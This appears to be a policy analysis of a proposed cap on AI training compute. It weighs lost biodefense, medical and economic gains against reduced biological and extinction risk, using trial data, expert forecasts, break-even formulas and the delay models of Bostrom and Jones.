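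To measure how much AI helps biodefense, Moulange proposes randomized controlled trials with expert defenders in government, universities and industry. The trials that Chan and colleagues review mostly test whether a model helps novices or other participants with tasks relevant to making a biological threat. None of them gives AI to working vaccine designers or surveillance staff and measures whether they do their jobs better. Benchmarks can't measure this either. On one test of specialized laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, but those scores don't show how much faster a virologist would finish a vaccine with the model's help.

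Like the productivity studies, a trial of the kind Moulange proposes would compare AI with no AI, so it would need a third group to estimate the loss from a cap. One group of surveillance analysts could work without a model, a second with the best model available when the cap would begin, and a third with a newer model. The difference between the second and third groups' results would be the estimated loss. If it were small, defenders would gain more from wider use of existing models than from another generation of them.

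Moulange wrote in 2025 that the people doing the most relevant work on countermeasures might have the worst access to AI, because government computer systems change slowly and academic grants seldom pay for much computing. He praised Google DeepMind for giving academic researchers early access to its biological models through its Trusted Tester programs, and wanted scientists on classified projects in national biodefense laboratories to get the same access. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun supplying the US government with versions of their general-purpose models.

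OpenAI promised in June 2025 to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for biology. When it released GPT-5 that August, it announced a special access program to give approved customers in fields such as biodefense a less restricted version. Anthropic added filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025 and can exempt vetted users from them. Moulange, writing after GPT-5 came out, knew many people in pandemic preparedness who had not yet benefited from any major company's access program.

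These restrictions affect how much of the loss a cap would cause. Suppose a new model would save a vaccine researcher ten hours a month, but its safeguards block the questions behind four of those hours. If a cap prevented the new model, she would lose the other six hours, or all ten if the developer would have given her vetted access. Similarly, Evo 2's developers, for safety reasons, left out the viruses that infect people, so a vaccine designer who gets little help from it with such a virus would lack that help even without a cap.

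Wider access programs would increase what biodefense loses under a cap, because defenders would be giving up more of what the next model could do. The programs would also help defenders get more from the models still in use during a freeze. In the first years of a freeze, this gain would probably be larger than the added loss, because the next model would be only slightly better and many defenders have not yet had full use of the current ones.

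## Whether a cap could raise total biological risk

A cap would keep better models from both people who want to start an outbreak and people who try to stop one. MIRI proposed a low limit partly because AI could help people make biological weapons. But if the next models would have helped defenders more than attackers, that limit would leave people more exposed to disease.

### How a cap could make people less safe

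Natural pandemics will continue whether or not governments cap AI training. Between the 1918 flu pandemic and Covid-19, the world had at least four other flu pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks, according to *Global health 2050*. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used simulations to estimate a 2 to 3% annual chance of another event as deadly as Covid-19, which would imply an 18 to 26% chance during a ten-year cap.

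Under a cap, attackers would keep the existing models, including their own copies of those with published weights. If those models already give a would-be attacker most of the help he can use, a cap would barely hinder him, but it would deny everyone else later improvements in detection, vaccine design and treatment that depend on better models. Drug companies and health departments would obey the cap, while a state that cheated could end up with a better model than anyone defending against it. A rollback would be worse, because defenders would have to stop using models that attackers could keep running from their own copies.

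In theory, a cap might also hold the world at the point where attackers have gained the most and defenders haven't caught up. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides favors attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. Nobody has shown that biology works the same way, and there are specific reasons to doubt it.

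### Why better models may help attackers more

In a 2025 report, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, found five asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Four of them favor attackers, as Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) explains. The table's last column is a judgment about what better AI would change.

| Asymmetry | Favors | Why | What better AI might change |
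|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | Pathogens multiply on their own, while vaccines need design, testing and delivery | Faster design, but little change in trials or delivery |
| Cost | Attackers | Causing an outbreak costs far less than protecting billions of people | Cheaper research for both sides, but doses and stockpiles still cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attackers | Defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens | Possibly a large gain for defenders, from tests and treatments that work against many pathogens |
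| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | Attackers can try again, but one missed pandemic is a disaster | Little |
| Access to money, laboratories and open science | Defenders | Attackers have to work in secret with fewer resources | A smaller advantage, if AI gives outsiders expertise |

Moulange concludes from these asymmetries that tools which help attackers and defenders equally aren't good enough. His example is protein design, which can produce a protein that blocks a disease about as easily as one that makes a disease worse. The attacker still has the other advantages.

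The asymmetries between attack and defense are weaker evidence against new models than they seem. They come from comparing one successful attack with complete protection, but partial protection saves lives too. They also don't account for how many people want to attack, and nearly everyone who uses biology tools is trying to cure or understand something. They don't apply to natural pandemics, in which nobody chooses the pathogen or tries again after a failure.

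The forum essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It responds to the argument for hurrying toward superintelligence because it could protect humanity from an engineered plague. AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the essay treats this as a side issue. It argues that if AI speeds up biology in general, people will learn how to make worse pathogens even if no model directly helps them, because researchers can't advance a science without also learning its dangerous parts.

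The essay supposes that, without AI speeding up progress, people would learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within about a hundred years. If AI packs a century of progress into a decade, they would learn this by 2036. The danger per discovery might be no higher than before, but governments would have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred. On this view it doesn't matter whether attack or defense is easier, because the chance of such a plague is now about zero and can only rise.

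One commenter objected that the essay assumes AI speeds up biology but not the work of managing its risks. Another cited software as a counterexample, since a developer can give defenders a powerful hacking model first so they can fix the flaws it finds. The same commenter conceded that nobody knows whether defense beats offense in biology, and that what is known isn't encouraging, because people can't patch their immune systems overnight.

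That reader also thinks some states may already be able to make a world-ending pathogen. If so, the risk is already above zero, and it does matter whether AI helps attack or defense more. The reader adds that the internet probably quadrupled the relevant risks, but few people would conclude that governments should have shut it down in 1995. The comparison is a fair warning against banning a technology because of one danger, but it doesn't show that better AI would reduce that danger.

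### Steering AI toward detection

A third reader objected to treating the choice as one between faster and slower AI. Developers could gather data and train models specifically for defense and monitoring, and governments could use AI to watch for early signs of an outbreak or attack. The reader thinks this could provide a lot of extra time, though not unlimited time, and would need safeguards against general surveillance.

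Moulange's preferred candidates are the detection and tracing tools described in the previous section. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists better surveillance and tracing as safeguards, along with checks on DNA order records. Most of these tools fit under the cap, and a treaty body could exempt the rest.

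RAND's later report, from August 2026, proposes nine measures against AI-enabled attacks and treats preparedness as a deterrent too, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). An attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the outbreak quickly.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* doubts that defensive technology will deter as much as people hope. It points out that there is no single balance between attack and defense, because the costs depend on who is attacking whom and for what. In its invented example, one country builds walls so strong that disease can't easily spread back out, which gives a hostile neighbor less reason to fear that a biological attack would infect its own people. The example involves walls rather than medicine, but a state with excellent vaccines for its own population might reason the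 same way. A lone attacker who doesn't expect to survive won't be deterred by the risk of being traced either. Steering toward detection would therefore reduce the harm from an attack more reliably than it would prevent one.

### A break-even model

These arguments disagree about the size of three numbers. Set the expected harm from all outbreaks under a cap to 1, and let:

- r be the share of that harm that comes from natural outbreaks, so that 1 − r comes from deliberate ones;
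- u be the factor by which models above the cap would multiply the harm from deliberate outbreaks;
- s be the fraction by which the defenses those models make possible would cut harm of both kinds.

Without the cap, the natural part stays at r and the deliberate part grows to u(1 − r). The better defenses then reduce both.

Harm without the cap = (1 − s) × (u(1 − r) + r)

A cap raises total biological risk if models above it would lead to defenses that prevent more harm than the models add. Suppose that under a cap, natural outbreaks cause 80% of the harm and deliberate outbreaks cause the other 20%, and that models above the cap would make deliberate outbreaks five times as harmful. If total harm under the cap is 1, then without the cap it would rise to 5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8 before any new defenses. The cap would raise total risk only if the new defenses cut that harm by more than about 44%.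 If natural outbreaks cause only 20% of the harm, the total would rise to 4.2 and the defenses would have to cut it by more than about 76%.

| Natural share of harm (r) | Cut that defenses must exceed if u = 5 | Limit on u if defenses cut harm by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 1.14 |

If new models improved defenses enough to cut all harm by a tenth, the cap would raise net risk only if those models made deliberate outbreaks less than 1.56 times as harmful as they would otherwise be, or less than 1.14 times in the second case.

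New models add harm equal to d = (u − 1)(1 − r), as a proportion of the harm under the cap. The break-even value of s is d ÷ (1 + d). This formula also covers the forum essay's case, where models would create a danger that didn't exist before. In that case u has no meaning, because it would multiply zero, but anyone willing to guess d directly can still use the formula.

Under a freeze, u covers only the increase in risk beyond what existing models cause. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic would be 0.3% with no AI, 0.5% with today's models and 1% with the models a cap would prevent. Then u is 2 (1% divided by 0.5%), because the freeze would leave the chance at 0.5%. Comparing 1% with 0.3% would overstate the cap's benefit, because attackers will have today's models anyway.

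The model favors the claim that a cap raises risk, because it assumes that defenses work equally well against natural and deliberate outbreaks. An attacker can pick a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. If the new defenses reduced only natural harm, they would have to eliminate natural pandemics to break even at r = 0.8 and u = 5. If they cut natural harm by 10% at the same r, u would have to stay below 1.4, compared with 1.56 when the cut applies to both kinds of harm.

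### How much newer models would add to the danger

The value u = 5 matches the best-known expert survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

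Most of the participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. If the experts were right about the fivefold increase in risk, it has already happened, and it would remain under a cap because o3 would still be available. The survey doesn't show how much more risk the next models would add.

The study of 153 novices mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), has since tested whether good scores on such tests translate into practical help. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half had only the internet. The others also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the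 safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is too small a difference to show whether models helped. However, 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

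The trial was too small for tasks this hard. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It also supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, and it tested only novices, who may gain less than people with some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst case.

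The trial can't provide a value for u either, because it compared using existing models with using none, as the productivity studies did. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

Forecasts are the best substitute. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 27% of people with access to AI models would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The 65 who answered again after learning the result lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. "Human-caused" includes accidental leaks as well as attacks, so the risk from attacks alone would be lower.

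The same people forecast that if someone repeated the trial, 7% of the group with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% at a 5% success rate, 0.7% at 25% and 1.3% at 50%. Interpolating linearly between the first two estimates gives a risk of about 0.42% at an 11% success rate. That implies a u of about 1.4 by 2030, compared with about 4.3 if AI let half of all novices succeed.

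The lower figure could easily be too low. These forecasters overestimated how much models helped in a laboratory, but participants in the earlier survey expected models to reach certain test results years later than they did. The forecasts also cover only the chance of an outbreak, so u is higher if better models would make an outbreak deadlier as well as more likely. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's 2026 report, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds have not been crossed.

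Safeguards would lower u. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept model weights private and protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards, and governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Relative to the 0.3% baseline, the multiplier falls from about 4.2 to 1.3. The multiplier with safeguards is probably a little higher than 1.3, because screening would also reduce the baseline.

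Companies have begun to apply some of these measures themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic, which announced in August that Claude had designed binders against 14 protein targets, withholds protein design and some other research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Withholding these abilities keeps u down, but also keeps s down unless vaccine researchers can get access.

### How much of the harm is natural

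The natural share of biological risk depends on what counts as harm. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics cause 2.5 million deaths a year on average, including the many years with none. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimate about 720,000 expected deaths a year from flu pandemics alone. They base this partly on six pandemics since the 1700s, each of which would have killed 2 million to 6 million people if it had struck in 2017.

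The chance of a deliberate outbreak is less uncertain than the number of deaths it would cause. The model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts with a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI made many more science graduates capable of an attack and helped them plan it, the chance would rise to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that toll, the experts' 0.3% yearly risk comes to about 4,200 deaths a year. Natural outbreaks would cause more than 99% of expected deaths at that risk, and even at the survey's 1.5%.

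On these figures, defenses that prevented 0.5% of natural pandemic deaths would save as many people as the extra attacks would kill. But the figures leave out the worst possibilities. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 5% chance that a natural one would. Spread over 92 years, the estimate for engineered pandemics comes to at least 1.1 million expected deaths a year, which would cut the natural share of expected deaths to about 70%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.01% from natural ones.

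| What counts as harm | Natural share (r) | Cut that defenses must exceed if u = 1.4 | If u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, 1.4 million per human-caused epidemic | 0.998 | Under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Expected deaths, including the 2008 survey's engineered pandemics | 0.70 | 11% | 55% |
| Chance of a pandemic that kills over a billion people | 0.33 | 21% | 73% |
| Existential catastrophe, using Ord's figures | 0.003 | 29% | 80% |

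The lower rows rest on opinions about events that have never happened, and people who attend conferences on global catastrophe are more likely than most people to expect one. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters, in which both the experts and the generalists ranked biology below AI and nuclear weapons as a cause of human-made catastrophe. Ord's 3% estimate also covers a century of technical progress, including AI. It therefore already includes some of what u is supposed to measure, and multiplying it by u exaggerates the danger.

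Natural pandemics are still a poor model for the worst engineered ones. A pathogen usually spreads better if it doesn't kill people too quickly, whereas an attacker might choose one for the harm it does. Someone who cares mainly about extinction should therefore use a very low r. Even if Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is ten times too high and the risk is 0.3%, r would be only 0.03.

### How much the defenses would save, and when

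Nobody has estimated s, but the vaccine arithmetic in the previous section gives a rough ceiling for one kind of outbreak. If models above the cap brought a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen ten days sooner, there would be about 15% fewer cases when it arrived, assuming the disease spread at Covid's average pace. Total harm would fall by less, because people would keep dying while the vaccine was being distributed. For a familiar pathogen such as flu, scientists can already design a vaccine in days, so the reduction would be close to zero. Better surveillance and treatments might reduce harm further. An average s of 5% seems reasonable for the first decade, though 1% or 15% would be hard to rule out.

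If AI defenses cut deaths from all epidemics by 5%, the effect of a cap on total deaths depends on how deadly human-caused epidemics would be. This estimate assumes 2.5 million natural epidemic deaths a year and a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic under a cap. If AI above the cap made attacks five times as likely (u = 5), a cap would raise expected deaths unless the average human-caused epidemic killed more than 11 million people. If it made them 1.4 times as likely (u = 1.4), that threshold would be about 126 million. A cap would therefore probably raise total deaths slightly if future attacks were like the ones in the bioterrorism model. It would probably lower the chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people, because defenses would have to cut that chance by at least a fifth to offset even the smaller increase in attacks.

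Timing somewhat strengthens the case for a cap. Anyone can question a new model on the day it comes out, but a vaccine that the model helps to design still has to go through trials and manufacturing, and a detection network needs money and staff. Suppose that natural outbreaks cause 80% of the harm, that new models immediately double the harm from deliberate ones, and that the defenses they help to build cut all harm by 20% once ready. If yearly harm under the cap is 1, yearly harm without it is 1.2 until the defenses arrive and 0.96 afterwards. Over ten years, total harm is lower without the cap only if the defenses arrive within about 20 months. If natural outbreaks cause 90% of the harm, the limit is about five and a half years.

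A longer cap looks worse by this measure, because the benefit of better defenses keeps adding up after they arrive. Extending the first example to 20 years gives the defenses more than three years to arrive instead of 20 months, assuming u stays at 2. If each new generation of models helped attackers more, the harm could keep rising too, and defenders would have to catch up each time.

A cap could also reduce the later danger by giving governments time to prepare with what they already have. Before more capable models arrived, governments could fund the vaccine libraries, standby factories and sequencing described in the previous section, and require DNA companies to screen every order. But they would have to choose to do this, and the United States has been cutting its genomic surveillance.

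## Adding up the losses and weighing them against the risk avoided

A cap would mean fewer healthy life-years for patients, lower economic output and less revenue for AI companies, and it could raise or lower the number of people who die in epidemics. Nobody appears to have published a total that combines these effects. Calculating one requires choosing a period, putting lives and money in the same unit, and counting each loss only once.

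### Putting lives and money in one unit

This estimate covers a ten-year freeze at 10^24 FLOP that begins in 2027. It includes health losses whenever they occur, because drug delays would mostly harm patients after 2035. It includes lost output only during the ten years of the cap, even though in the sixfold case the capped world would still be about six and a half years behind when the cap ended. If that gap closed steadily over three more years, including the output lost in those years would raise the middle total by about $1.7 trillion.

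Merali's figures for task time imply that a rollback would reduce US output by an extra $0.3 trillion to $0.7 trillion, if people used AI for half the tasks it can help with and new models caught up after three and a half years.

For health, the usual starting point is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which comes to $250,000 per year of life. The table below applies $250,000 to every healthy life-year worldwide. People in poorer countries can't pay as much to avoid risks, and using a world average of $50,000 would cut the health losses to a fifth.

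A discount rate converts future losses into today's money. At 3% a year, a $100 loss ten years from now counts as $74. Analysts discount money because money invested today grows. That reason doesn't carry over neatly to lives, since a death in 2045 is as great a loss to the person as a death in 2030. But an analyst who discounts money and not lives will always find it better to put off health spending for another year, because the money would grow and save more lives later. The table gives the total both ways. For health the choice matters less than it seems, because people will pay more for an extra year of life as they get richer. If that value rose by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate would in effect be 1%.

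The total has to exclude drug revenue. A drug that adds 50,000 healthy life-years in a year is worth $12.5 billion at $250,000 per life-year. If patients and insurers pay the manufacturer $3 billion for it, they are paying for part of that $12.5 billion, so adding the $3 billion would count it twice. The total excludes AI companies' revenue and market value for a similar reason. A firm that subscribes to Claude pays for it out of the value of the time its staff save, which the output estimate already includes. The table does include the temporary slump that Furman's simulation implies if data center building stopped.

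The total leaves out private use of chatbots, because output figures mostly exclude it. If better models would have raised the consumer surplus Americans get from chatbots, about $100 billion, by 10% a year, a freeze would add $0.6 trillion to the loss.

### The combined estimate

The low case assumes that training methods improve 16-fold a year and that people use AI for a quarter of the tasks it can help with. The middle case assumes sixfold improvement and half the tasks, and the high case assumes threefold improvement and all the tasks. Each case assumes that the rest of the world, which produces about three times as much as the United States, would lose half as large a share of its output. M marks cells that rest mainly on measurements or a published simulation, and A marks cells that rest mainly on assumption.

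| Loss from a ten-year cap, in trillions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health lost to delayed drugs, worldwide | 0.01 (A) | 2.5 (A) | 47 (A) |
| US output, ordinary tasks | 0.9 (M) | 2.4 (M) | 5.8 (A) |
| US output, slower research | 0 (A) | 0.7 (A) | 2.2 (A) |
| Output in the rest of the world | 1.4 (A) | 4.7 (A) | 12 (A) |
| US slump if the AI buildout stops | 0 (A) | 0.2 (A) | 0.4 (M) |
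| **Total** | **2.3** | **10.5** | **67** |
| Total at a 3% discount rate | 1.9 | 8 | 46 |
| Net biological risk, not in the total | Gain of 15 (A) | Could be either | Loss of 8 (A) |

Only three cells rest mainly on evidence. Almost half of the middle total is a guess about countries where nobody has run trials like Merali's. Health losses make up 70% of the high total, and they depend on the assumption that half of all new drugs need models above the cap.

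A cap's effect on epidemic deaths could be as large as all its other effects combined in the middle case. If defenses built with better models would cut epidemic deaths by 5% and human-caused epidemics stay as small as the bioterrorism model implies, a cap would cause about 1.2 million more deaths over the decade. If pandemics that kill a billion people are as likely as the 2008 survey suggested, it would prevent about 2.4 million deaths.

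### The claim that a pause would cost 680 million lives

A calculation that circulates in online debates gives a far higher loss. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, 680 million people would die over ten years, or 8.3% of everyone alive. The calculation also assumes that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. The pause would then spare a person alive today a 1% risk of dying because of AI, but they would face an average 8.3% risk of dying of something else while waiting.

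By the same numbers, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. A pause that led to 680 million deaths would therefore have to lower the risk by 8.3 points to break even.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first day of the pause, including deaths in wars and car crashes and deaths of people who can't get existing medicines. It also assumes that a ten-year pause delays AI by ten years. If the delay were 6.6 years, as in the sixfold case, the toll would be about 450 million.

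Counting every death equally also raises the break-even cut, because most people who die in a given decade are old. If AI would have given each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, counting years of life instead lowers the break-even cut from 8.3 points to about 2.

The next table compares these figures with the losses estimated above. It converts dollars into lives at $10 million each.

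| What the cap would cost | Lives, or the equivalent | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Low total | 230,000 | 0.003 points |
| Middle total | 1 million | 0.013 points |
| High total | 6.7 million | 0.08 points |
| AI would have prevented 1% of all deaths | 6.8 million | 0.08 points |
| AI would have raised drug approvals tenfold | 135 million | 1.6 points |
| AI would have prevented every death, 6.6-year lag | 450 million | 5.5 points |
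| AI would have prevented every death, ten-year lag | 680 million | 8.3 points |

If a life-year is valued at $50,000, a cap would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.05 percentage points, rather than 0.013, to justify the middle total, because lost output would count for more relative to lives. A cap that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would easily justify the losses in the first four rows but not those in the last three. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much medicine the forbidden models would deliver, and the trial evidence so far supports the upper rows.

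Matthew Barnett (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. (He is not the MIRI researcher of the same surname.) He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die during those ten years. If AI would have prevented only 1% of deaths in that decade, the ten-year delay he rejects would save about 12 times as many lives as would be lost because of it.

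### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what would follow if AI could end most deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model asks whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

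(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, so that they lived another 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% limit therefore depends on superintelligence curing aging.

In the next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is the chance of dying of something else that year. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year removes 5 points, and waiting stays worthwhile for 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, the same research removes only half a point in the first year, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

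| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because it shrinks the value of living for centuries. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. A delay of about ten years is best only for someone who thinks the danger is very high and safety research is moderately productive.

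He then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly, so he assumes they would remove risk at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the system is five years away, and the best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the risk started at 20% and 1.3 years if it started at 50%. If people could also choose how fast to get there, the best policy in the model would be to hurry through the five years and then pause.

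In this model, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would come at the wrong time unless superintelligence is only one or two training runs away. MIRI's limit is low because MIRI fears superintelligence might be that close.

Two of Bostrom's other points weaken the case against a cap. He expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly, because trials and distribution take time. The enormous losses in his model therefore come from delaying superintelligence itself, and the combined estimate is a better guide to the losses from a cap that delays lesser models. He also finds that the best pause gets longer if medicine improves by other means. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, a fall in the death rate to his post-superintelligence level lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Biologists could keep pursuing treatments for aging under a cap,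 since most specialized models fit below it.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones considers higher incomes as well as longer lives. In his first model, AI raises income by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. A year of life, valued at $250,000, is worth about six times the roughly $40,000 an American consumes in a year. He shows that people should keep using the AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here.

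The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on gamma, the coefficient of risk aversion. When gamma is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and when it is 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling as income grows. With a gamma of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk for 57% more income. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit falls to 5, and they should never start.

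In his second model the risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| What AI would bring | Gamma just above 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Economists often set the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra income loses value to people, at 2 or more. At those values, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they make up for lost life directly, without depending on the value of extra income. The medical benefits of AI are therefore again the most important input to the comparison.

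The table compares using AI now with never using it, whereas a temporary cap only postpones it. In a rerun of Jones's second model with a gamma of 2 and AI starting in year ten, if AI would bring 10% growth and carries a 3% risk today, the delay is worthwhile if the risk is below about 1.7% when the delay ends. If AI would also halve the death rate and carries a 10% risk today, the risk has to fall to about 5%. These reductions in risk are far larger than the 0.013 points that the middle total requires, because Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, far above anything in the current productivity figures.

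Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed the best solutions, and with the corrected code a pause is better in some cases where the published table showed otherwise. Jones also notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a death risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, a country should spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing AI risk, even if it places no value on future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, and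 in some scenarios the recommended spending exceeds 20% of output, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

In the middle case, a freeze would cost the United States about $330 billion a year, or roughly 1% of output. Jones's estimates would justify paying that much for safety. But they assume that the safety measures work, and the same money might reduce the risk more if spent on safety research.

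### Whether people not yet born should count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If ten future generations of 8 billion people counted as much as those alive now, the break-even cut in risk for the 680 million claim would fall from 8.3 percentage points to about 0.75. In an earlier essay, Bostrom estimated that humanity's descendants could number more than 10^23. With that many people, almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any delay, and many people take this as a reason to distrust the argument.

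The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Another critic, commenting on the paper, argues that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on slim hopes of immortality.

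Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth and studied it as one part of a larger picture. Another commenter defended the view as closer to how people behave. The commenter argued that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and that survey participants don't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly.

Barnett replies that an asteroid would end civilization on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilization of their own. He would still call that a disaster for the 8 billion people who died, but not one that erases 10^23 future lives. His argument depends on whether such systems would have lives worth caring about, which nobody knows. He also thinks that effects over billions of years are too hard to predict to guide policy.

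In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With a gamma of 2 and infinite income, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many people find the first worse.

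### How much safety a delay would buy

A delay reduces risk only if people learn something useful during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes the trade-off for a one-month delay. What researchers learn makes all later development safer, but people remain exposed to existing models in the meantime. Both effects favor an early pause, because nearly all the danger is still ahead and current models are less dangerous than later ones will be. But lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and Bostrom prefers a late pause because he thinks researchers will learn much faster from the strong system itself. No experiment has settled whether these drawbacks outweigh the advantages of an early pause.

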